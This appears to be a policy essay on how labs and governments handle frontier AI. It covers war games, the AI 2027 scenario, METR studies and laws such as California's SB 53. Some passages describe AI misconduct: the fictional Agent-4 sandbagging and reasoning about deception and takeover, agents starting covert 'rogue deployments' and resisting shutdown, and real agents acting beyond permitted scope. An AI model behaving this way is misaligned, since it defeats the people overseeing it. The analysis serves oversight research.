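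Labs have a much larger role in Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to "radically transformative AI" that researchers first developed in 2018. Teams represent governments and technology companies, such as China, the United States, Google, Microsoft or Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They total almost 200 hours of play, so the average game lasted more than twice as long as one of RAND's.

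In these games, corporate and national interests diverge in ways that would be hard to convey in a briefing. Companies tend to stress safety to governments but often give it a low priority internally while they race each other. American companies and American leaders often disagree about using AI in autonomous weapons, and settle the matter with deals over policy or resources. Governments usually make policy slowly and in reaction to events, and deal with the effects of one generation of AI while companies are working on the next.

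The divergence has limits. Companies generally side with their own government as the race goes on, and several teams often reach transformative AI at about the same time. The losing bloc sometimes uses military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Teams usually cooperate only when a state intervenes, typically through nationalisation in China or a public-private partnership in the United States, and even then deception is common. By the time a company announces a breakthrough, the player representing the American government has dealt with it for several turns and has had the chance to catch it misleading people, whereas players in Two Moonshots have no such history.

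Labs have begun to hold their own exercises. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies were preparing internally for the aftermath of a disaster. If officials and labs continue to practise separately, each will have to guess how the other would behave.

### How the exercises grade

The grades from the written scenarios work for exercises too, with the crisis taking the place of the plot.

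| Exercise | Research speed-up | Internal deployment | Compute allocation | Small groups in labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots, summary | Absent | Changes the outcome | Absent | Absent |
| Robot Insurgency, full report | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Viral Uplift, summary | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| European exercises, summary | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Red Kraken | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
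| Intelligence Rising, executive summary and introduction | Absent | Changes the outcome | Absent | Changes the outcome |

Two Moonshots gets its one high grade, for internal deployment, because the company has a system that officials can't yet assess, and the second turn depends on that system. The grade is generous, since the summary doesn't mention anyone at the company using the system. Officials in the European exercises also depended on a developer, but those exercises get no credit for internal deployment because FlowGPT is already widely used outside the company that developed it.

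In Intelligence Rising, theft of trained models or algorithmic secrets is one of the most common events, and it is worthwhile only because companies have something others lack. The grade for small groups reflects the players who represent a company and decide to put safety second. Teams also compete for researchers, data and compute, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat compute as something to accumulate and don't discuss how a company divides it. They mention that progress in the game may accelerate but don't attribute this to AI doing AI research.

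### What a game can show

Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and Smith and colleagues recommend games for problems whose important factors are still unclear. Games are good at showing what experienced people want to know when they have to decide quickly. The repeated requests for independent technical judgement suggest that this is one of those things. The requests are convincing partly because most of these scenarios were about something else, so nobody had prompted the players to complain about labs.

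We can learn much less from the topics that players did not raise. Players who have just heard about a cyberattack in Los Angeles are unlikely to ask how a lab in San Francisco divides its chips. The requests also don't show that a measure would work or be worth the trade-offs, because a player in a RAND exercise can ask for any number of new capabilities without giving anything up. Players in Red Kraken at least had to choose, because their tokens were limited.

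The results also depend on who plays. Only 17 of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and in one run nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND invited people partly because they had worked on AI or shown an interest in it, so typical officials might be less curious about how AI works than the players were. RAND analysts decided from their notes which issues had been critical. The team also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

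The evidence from Intelligence Rising has different weaknesses. Its findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, although an independent person collected them in structured interviews. One stated purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and the race is part of its design, so the game can't show that real companies would race. It also can't show that a few people would control a real lab, because a handful of players stand in for the whole company, including its board, investors and thousands of staff.

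An exercise cannot establish how likely its crisis is, though people sometimes treat it as if it could. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) argues that for thirty years, serious people have rehearsed cybersecurity catastrophes and the media have taken the rehearsals as a sign that the catastrophes are coming. Lawson is criticizing the AI companies' own exercises, but his warning applies equally to a game in which a lab secretly automates its research, since playing it would not make a fast research speed-up any more probable.

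A game could test whether information about labs changes what officials recommend. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat Robot Insurgency with players who can trace the attack quickly, to see how much that helps. The same approach would work for Two Moonshots if only some groups knew what the company had been doing before it asked for help.

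## How do AI-safety forecasters build scenarios around labs?

Players in Two Moonshots first hear from the AI company when it claims to have AGI. *AI 2027* follows its fictional company, OpenBrain, for two years before a similar announcement, and OpenBrain's staff use the announced system for the last four months of that period. OpenBrain's models speed up its research, and the company keeps the best ones unreleased and uses them to help build better models.

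Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the forecasters who wrote the scenario. They kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending, rather than choosing the ending first. They discarded the draft and started over several times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, so their methods were closer to RAND's than the results suggest.

Much of the pattern was already in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), which Pavel and colleagues cite. Aschenbrenner argued that once AI could do the work of AI researchers, a lab could run vast numbers of copies and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He thought lab security was far too weak to keep the results from China, and he expected the American government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028. *AI 2027* links to his chapter on security at the point where Chinese spies appear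 inside OpenBrain. It adds dates, numbers and decision-makers, and portrays a much more hesitant government than Aschenbrenner did.

### How OpenBrain gets faster

In the scenario AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals and is also racing a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent. OpenBrain automates AI research first because each gain there speeds up the next. Coding is a good place to start, since a computer can often check whether code works and the company has plenty of its own code to train on.

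*AI 2027* measures the research speed-up with an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which counts only progress in algorithms. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take but excludes growth in computing power, which contributes about half of AI progress. When the multiplier reaches 10, overall AI progress is therefore only about five times faster than normal.

A high multiplier also doesn't remove the limits on what research can find. If human researchers would exhaust a line of improvement in five to ten years, research sped up by a multiplier of 100 would exhaust it in roughly 18 to 36 days, and progress along that line would then stop.

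Agent-1 multiplies OpenBrain's research pace by 1.5 in early 2026, later versions of it by 2, and Agent-2 by 3 in January 2027. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but it is only as good as a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff at deciding which experiments are worth running. Each human researcher now manages a team of AIs.

The safety team finds that an escaped Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites these dangers as its reason for not releasing the model, but it also wants to concentrate on internal research, and further training is still improving the model. The forecasters find it ironic that OpenBrain uses safety researchers' worries to argue for telling the public less, since those researchers had worried about this kind of internal use, which could make progress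 too fast for people to follow.

Agent-3 arrives in March, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times normal speed. This only quadruples the pace of research, which the forecasters attribute to diminishing returns from extra coding and to bottlenecks elsewhere. They call the fourfold figure an uncertain best guess. By September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and running at about 50 times human thinking speed. The company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and would go faster if it had more computing power for experiments.

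| Date | Best internal model | Speed-up, algorithms only | What the public has | What the US government knows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 | Not stated | Agent-0 | OpenBrain's assurance that Agent-1 will refuse malicious requests | OpenBrain |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, improved | 1.5x | Agent-1, once rivals match Agent-0 | Nothing new stated | OpenBrain's executives |
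| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3x | Agent-1 and the cheaper Agent-1-mini | About 50 officials know Agent-2's full capabilities | OpenBrain, which withholds Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4x | Agent-1 and Agent-1-mini | Security agencies have had a presentation on Agent-2 | OpenBrain, with military and intelligence staff on its security team |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10x | Agent-1 and Agent-1-mini | The president and his advisers have seen an early Agent-3 | OpenBrain |
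| August 2027 | Agent-3, with Agent-4 planned | 25x | Agent-3-mini, released in July | The White House realises that AIs now dominate AI research | OpenBrain, under tighter White House security orders |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50x | Agent-3-mini | OpenBrain's assurance that its systems are obedient | OpenBrain's leadership |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 | 70x, in the slowdown ending | Agent-3-mini, and press reports about Agent-4 | The evidence that Agent-4 may be working against the company | A committee of company leaders and officials |

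The forecasters dated these steps by estimating how long humans alone would take to get from one milestone to the next, then shortening each period according to how much AI would help. In their scenario, an AI that can replace the best human coder arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence follows in December. They think the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slow end, that year's events would take about five years, long enough for elections, legislation and treaty talks that don't fit into the scenario's timeline.

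In the scenario, government officials know about OpenBrain's AIs but depend on the company to tell them what their information means. The 50 officials who know about Agent-2 in January include 15 from the White House, ten from the Department of Defense and only five from the government's AI Safety Institute. At OpenBrain, another 200 people know about it, of whom 140 work on making models more capable and ten on alignment. When the president asks in August whether the AIs are really on America's side, the company assures him that they are.

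People outside this circle see much less. The public gets Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3, four months after OpenBrain starts using the full version. At the June multiplier, OpenBrain makes about ten months of ordinary algorithmic progress during each month of delay. British government testers see nothing, because OpenBrain agreed to share models with them before deployment but defined deployment as release outside the company.

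### Which events need a lab?

We can test whether an event in a scenario depends on a lab dynamic by removing the dynamic and checking whether the event still happens. This is how we found weak references to labs in the security scenarios, and it works here too.

In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2, a model built by the fictional US lab OpenBrain, in February 2027. The attackers use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers, take roughly 4% of the model from each, and finish in under two hours. An AI that monitors network traffic flags the transfer, and OpenBrain tells the White House. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese lab, which do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

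The theft would still make sense without most of the lab plot. Chinese leaders had already considered stealing Agent-1 even though it was publicly available, because customers can use a model without getting its weights, the numbers needed to run it independently. They also had a military motive for stealing Agent-2, since thousands of copies could search for security flaws at once. But the theft would matter less if AI did little to speed up research, because DeepCent would have stolen a product that would soon be out of date. In the scenario, Agent-2 can do AI research, which helps DeepCent stay within two months of OpenBrain in August.

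The October leak depends far more on internal deployment. Researchers have noticed that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, which suggests that it has been holding back on purpose. Tools for reading its internal activity also pick up thoughts about deception and AI takeover. The alignment team describes its concerns in a memo, which a whistleblower gives to the *New York Times*. The public learns on the same day that Agent-4 exists and that it may be out of control.

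If OpenBrain had been selling Agent-4, there would have been no secret model to expose, and outside researchers could have looked for the same signs. The secrecy also makes the reaction worse. Congress issues subpoenas, and allied governments learn that they had seen only glimpses of obsolete models.

In their notes, the forecasters explain why they think Agent-4, the disloyal AI, would do better to stay in its data centre than to escape. By staying, it could keep the company's trust and design its own successor, though they list several reasons why they could be wrong. Humans catch Agent-4 in this episode, but the forecasters think it very plausible that nobody would catch a system this capable.

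After the leak, the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, which includes both officials and company leaders. A similar committee could exist in a story without automated research, because the government is also worried about jobs and a private company's growing power, but it would have different work to do. The Oversight Committee's first big decision is whether OpenBrain should stop using Agent-4, a question that arises only because the company has come to depend on a model it has never released. The committee also becomes a possible route to power for its members. Congress and the courts play little part because the forecasters consider them too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to stop the company.

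*AI 2027* has two endings, and the votes of two committee members determine which one happens. If the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030, but if it votes 6–4 to slow down, some humans stay in control.

Those who want to continue argue that the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. A two-month pause would mean losing two months of progress at the normal pace of research, which the committee could probably accept, but more than eight years of algorithmic progress at 50 times that pace. The dilemma would be much weaker without the research speed-up, and it would take a different form if ten people were not making the decision. The vote is a poor guide to how a real committee would split, because the forecasters first wrote the ending they found most plausible, then added a more hopeful one that starts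 from the same point. They prefer the decision to slow down, but do not recommend everything that follows from it.

The slowdown is also surprisingly short, with superintelligence arriving in April 2028, four months later than in the other ending. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who catch copies of Agent-4 contradicting each other. The company then shuts the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is much easier to monitor but speeds up research by a factor of only 20. To protect the American lead, the president has the rival companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

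When *AI 2027* is graded the same way as the security scenarios, research speed-up, internal deployment and decisions by small groups all count as changing the outcome, while compute allocation counts only as mentioned. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run Agent-3 and 25% for experiments. A supplement gives more detail, but no one in the story argues over this split and no event depends on it. The forecasters' speed-up figures depend on the split, however, so a planner who wanted to change those figures would have to start with it.

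The gaps in *AI 2027* are nearly the reverse of RAND's. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI becomes so important in the scenario that "the history of the world becomes the history of AI". Most countries do little except react. Taiwan, the setting for Red Kraken, stays in the background as a place where a war might start, so an official preparing for a blockade would learn little from the story.

### From a prediction to a plan

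In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second large scenario, *AI 2040*. It describes "Plan A", which is what the forecasters think governments should do, not what they expect to happen. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and countries deter each other by threatening to destroy computing power.

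The newer scenario, *AI 2040*, is much less optimistic about the leading lab than *AI 2027*. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can stop and rebuild because it is ahead and then gets its rivals' compute. *AI 2040* assumes that the leading lab will have only a small lead and will not slow down alone. It also warns that success at alignment could leave "a tiny group of people, or possibly just a single individual" in control of the only superintelligences for some months. It spreads the technology among many companies partly to address that risk.

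Governments have a larger and earlier role in Plan A than in *AI 2027*, where the White House sets up its committee after a newspaper has revealed Agent-4 to the public. Under Plan A, governments can follow the research as it happens and enforce limits on it, so they don't have to rely on a whistleblower or a company's assurances. But anyone running a covert project can read the same research. Plan A therefore depends on governments being able to find large hidden stocks of computing power, a hard intelligence problem that security planners know more about than AI forecasters do.

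The forecasters chose to write a story because they think most AI policy proposals stop looking workable when someone tries to describe, in plausible detail, a world where the proposals succeed. They call this test "scenario scrutiny". It would be useful for security scenarios too, since many of those end with a list of recommendations and never show how the recommendations would work in the next crisis.

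One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, objected that Plan A assumes political leaders will have adopted the safety community's view of AI by 2028, including its belief that AI policy and relations with China are inseparable. The reader also asked why the American government does not take over the companies. The reader argued that the Defense Production Act and past nationalisations offer legal routes, that AI companies are unpopular, and that presidential candidates would compete to propose the simplest drastic solution. A government that believed superintelligence was coming might not leave it in private hands.

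The objection is strong, particularly since *AI 2027* had dealt with nationalisation. In that scenario, the cabinet discusses it in February 2027, and the president's technology-industry advisers talk him out of it. In the slowdown ending, he brings the trailing companies into OpenBrain under a form of soft nationalisation. A plan that relies on private companies to keep developing AI under an international treaty needs to explain at least as well why the government lets them.

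### The dates move

Plan A's dates are also a problem, because the forecasters' timelines have changed a good deal since April 2025. They then considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median forecasts, the dates by which they thought it was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best human coders was 2030. In July 2025, changes to the forecasting model made its median a year and a half later.

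Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events. They found that progress on its quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast, while most of its other predictions were on schedule. If that pace continued, fully automated coding would arrive in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in compute and staff to cause further delay. By July 2026, newer data had raised the figure to about 75%. The forecasters were grading their own predictions, and the result depended on how they averaged them. Taking the mean of individual predictions, instead of grouping them into categories first, had already given 75% in February.

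Meanwhile, the forecasters' expected dates were getting earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines full coding automation as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) brought the dates forward slightly and added a forecasting method based on how much AI speeds up engineers inside the companies. The earlier method relied on the length of coding tasks that models could complete, which outsiders can measure on released models.

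The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company with such a system would do better relying on AI alone than employing the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

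The main reason was a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, this gives a research speed-up of roughly 1.7, which Lifland and colleagues calculate is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The 1.7 covers AI progress as a whole, so it is not directly comparable with the multipliers in the table, which cover only algorithms.

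Their own model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance, even on Kokotajlo's assumptions, and they had not worked out why the model was wrong. Their simpler methods mostly point to the second half of 2027, although one that extrapolates from staff members' estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

METR's team had access that few outsiders get. It spent 11 weeks on the study, looked at internal data and interviewed staff, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its study omits the specific evidence for this. An official with only that version would have to accept an important step in the argument without being able to check it.

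Under the new forecast, the deal in *AI 2040* would come about two years after the first superhuman AI researcher. The theft in *AI 2027* also becomes a more immediate worry, since Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training such a system and perhaps the model itself. They previously proposed waiting for a treaty, but now write that the whole industry would ideally pause first and an international agreement would follow, which means the companies would have to act before governments do.

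## What runs inside labs before release, and what would a government know?

Real frontier labs, like the fictional OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, use their most capable models before anyone else can, and the American government learns about this mainly from what the companies choose to tell it. A California law now requires large labs to report on the dangers of internal use, but not on how much faster their research has become, even though most of the plot of *AI 2027* depends on that speedup.

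### Why a check at release comes too late

METR's study of Anthropic brought the AI-safety forecasts forward in November 2026. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had already argued that labs and outside testers, METR included, were relying too heavily on tests just before public release. Such tests make sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users, but a powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Someone might steal it, a few employees might misuse it, or it might pursue goals its developers never intended while doing the company's work. A test that comes after months of internal use can't prevent any of this. People who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology have to take strong security measures long before they use the results, and METR thinks AI developers should too.

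Training a model is also harder to undo than releasing it. A company can end its customers' misuse by withdrawing the model, and end the risks of internal use by telling staff to stop using it. But the weights still exist, and without strong security someone could steal them.

Three months later, Stix and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by reasoning that companies have an incentive to keep their best researcher-model to themselves. They add that the internal version of a model may differ from the one on sale, with fewer safeguards, wider permissions and more sensitive work, such as research on its own successor. They worry most that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could shape later models, or that a company could gain great economic and political power before anyone outside noticed. Rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides already cover work inside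 the organisation that develops them. These rules limit who may handle the material and require the developer to evaluate the risks and share critical safety information.

Tests before release still have a purpose despite both arguments. METR considers them necessary because they can stop customers from using a model for cybercrime or weapons. How much is lost by testing late also depends on how long staff have already had the model. If they had it for only a week before customers did, waiting until release to test it would make little difference.

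### How long outsiders wait

Claude Mythos Preview provides one measured delay, since Anthropic's staff used it for 42 days before the company announced it.

The second case is a METR study, dated February–March 2026, of the most capable models that four companies had internally. METR published the results on May 19, at least seven weeks after the period the study covered.

In the third case, the work itself took less than four days. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated AI agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The paper cites OpenAI's account to support the point that the agents inside companies are now the real frontier of AI. A government that received monthly reports would probably have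 heard about the run only after it ended.

These delays are shorter than the four months the public waits for a weaker version of Agent-3 in *AI 2027*. How much they matter depends on the research speed-up. At a speed-up of about 1.7, which METR's figures for Anthropic implied in November, the company would make about ten weeks of ordinary progress in six weeks. At a speed-up of ten, it would make more than a year of ordinary progress in the same time.

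Any list like this one is also biased because it omits models that companies never announce. Outsiders can measure a delay only after it ends.

### Outsiders inside four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report shows that outsiders can examine a lab's unreleased models if the lab lets them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies were using them. For the study, METR ran six benchmarks and gave agents eight open-ended challenges. It also used public reports and incidents that the companies had reported to it privately.

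The agents were already doing significant engineering work. They could finish some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, if checking the work took little effort. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an opponent's actions.

METR mainly asked whether agents could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months as the models improved. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents in internal use at all the leading AI companies acted outside their permitted scope during 2026.

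METR thinks this kind of assessment, which looks at a whole company and can run at regular intervals, is more promising for judging misaligned AI than an assessment of one model at its release. That seems right, at least for internal deployment, because a company may use several unreleased models together, and a document about the model it sells won't describe them.

But METR cannot compel a company to give it access, and government officials may see only a public version of its findings with much of the evidence removed, as with its later study of Anthropic.

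### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted on September 29, 2025, is more demanding. The title of the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first frontier AI law. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's collection of AI laws and policies, gives the full text. The law applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties are for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

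These large developers must publish a safety framework that covers internal use. It must explain how the company reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, how it protects the weights of unreleased models, and what it does about a model that gets around human oversight.

Other duties apply only when a company "deploys" a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A company that keeps a model to itself therefore never has to publish a transparency report on it. OpenBrain uses the same loophole in *AI 2027*. California's legislators saw the problem and added a requirement for a separate, confidential report on internal use.

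| Channel | What it covers | Who receives it | How soon | Research use inside the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary federal testing | Mainly hacking, biological and chemical risks | The Commerce Department's testing centre | No legal deadline | Not a stated focus |
| SB 53 transparency report | Intended uses and limits, with risk assessments from large developers | The public | At or before release | No |
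| SB 53 internal-use summary | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Only where it creates catastrophic risk |
| SB 53 incident report | Critical safety incidents | The same office | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, but mostly after someone is hurt |

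The three-month reporting schedule is too slow for the pace of the work. If report dates are unrelated to when new models appear, one will fall within a 42-day period of internal use a little less than half the time. California could therefore easily have learned about a model like Mythos Preview from the newspapers first. Even a summary that arrived in time would mention the model only if the company had assessed the catastrophic risk of using it internally.

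The law also defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control. A model that doubles the pace of AI research does not meet this definition. It may make a catastrophic risk more likely, but the company has to make that connection itself.

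Some companies include the speed-up threshold in their safety policies. Anthropic does, and METR has reviewed its assessment of the risks from automated research. The state might then learn something about the speed-up, but only because of the company's own policy. A competitor with a different policy could comply fully with the law and report nothing about the speed-up.

The incident rules have a larger gap. Stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. China's theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027* would apparently not be reportable in California on the day it happened. A company does have to report a model that deceives it to defeat its controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

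The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the internal-use reports to staff who specifically need to know. The law allows the office or the state's Attorney General to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, but it doesn't list the internal-use reports among the documents they may pass on. The National Security Council could therefore hear about an accident in a lab through this channel, but it has no assured way of getting the routine reports that might have given it earlier warning.

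### New York, Brussels and people who talk

New York's RAISE Act, a closely related law, could also provide information. Pistillo and colleagues say companies could disclose how far they have automated research in the safety frameworks, protocols and transparency reports required under California and New York law, among other places. They don't suggest that companies are already required to do so.

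Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models commit to sharing safety and security reports on their models with the European Commission's AI Office. This gives a government body outside the United States a regular source of information about American labs, but only those that sign. Pistillo and colleagues also object that model reports in general describe individual models at public release, not how a company organises its research.

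Whether wider European and American rules reach internal use depends partly on their wording. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 legal texts, some in force and some only proposed, and found that most could support a reading of "deploy" broader than public or commercial release. A few explicitly included internal use. But a company can contest a broad reading for a long time, so these texts may be of little help to an official who needs the information within days. Miles Brundage has also pointed to internal deployment as a possible loophole.

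Employees are the one source of information that doesn't depend on the company's judgement about what to report. In 2025, METR asked for much stronger whistleblower protections so that someone would speak up if a lab broke its published policies. SB 53 names whistleblower protections as a key instrument and exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information about these reports each year.

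But a whistleblower may come forward late or not at all. In *AI 2027*, the leak about Agent-4 comes about a month after OpenBrain starts using it. That is quite fast for a leak, but in that month the fictional company makes about four years' worth of algorithmic progress. An employee also has to recognise that something is wrong, and most of the staff would probably see faster research as good news.

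### The federal government's testers

The most relevant federal body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, when leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes how the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and told it to focus more on AI's commercial potential. It still evaluated models. It got its present name in 2026, which reflects the president's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence".

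In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the standards institute NIST sets out the official mandate of its centre. The centre is the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial systems. It can make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It is to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

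The list doesn't include automated AI research, but it only gives examples, so CAISI could probably test for it if a developer agreed. It is less clear how a mandate written for commercial systems applies to a model that a company doesn't intend to sell. The centre also works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on evaluations, so some officials may know more than is public.

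According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A new director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will bring politics into technical findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

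The public also sees less of the centre's work. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an instruction to the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. Its website does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month that anyone can download. That kind of model is the easiest for an outsider to examine and the least useful for learning what unreleased models an American lab has.

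The White House also has a voluntary testing scheme, which it completed in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The tests cover hacking, a sensible priority after a summer of AI break-ins, but not research ability. More than a month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration had still not published the text, so outsiders could not check whether companies had promised to submit a model before their own staff started using it.

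In September, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check what they do, according to the AP. The following month, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the country should not accept high-stakes uses of AI on faith in institutions alone, without verifiable evidence.

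### Bills that would change this

Proposals in Congress would give federal officials a right to much of this information, but none had become law by late November 2026. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive reports of critical safety incidents from all frontier developers. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use.

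The bill defines incidents more broadly than California does. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control both count, whether or not anyone is hurt. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four triggers require no harm. Under this bill, OpenBrain would have to report the theft of Agent-2.

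"Very large" developers, meaning those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. The verifier could look at unredacted material at any time. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

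The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewing a final order would require a new finding. The company could challenge the order in court. This would be a large change for the officials in a crisis exercise, because they would have a legal way to stop work on a model that no customer had ever used.

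The bill would stop states from imposing their own new obligations on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and the summary names SB 53 and the RAISE Act as targets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports. The bill could spare companies from reporting the same incident twice without going this far, because SB 53 already lets a company meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, once California has approved that rule.

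The FRONTIER Act would not close the gap over research speed either. It uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as California, with the same threshold of $1 billion in damage, so a company whose research had become five times faster would still have no clear duty to report it. An independent verifier with full access would probably notice the speedup, but a verifier's job under the bill is to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, not to tell the government how fast AI is advancing.

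Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security step in when a model took a risky action that its developer had not intended (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026).

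The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce issue emergency orders, and would make those orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Kill Switch Act would give an overlapping power to Homeland Security. Congress would have to decide which department acts, and that department would need the reports, because it can't order the shutdown of an unreleased model it doesn't know exists.

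Rep. Moran has also written the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a bill that would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce.

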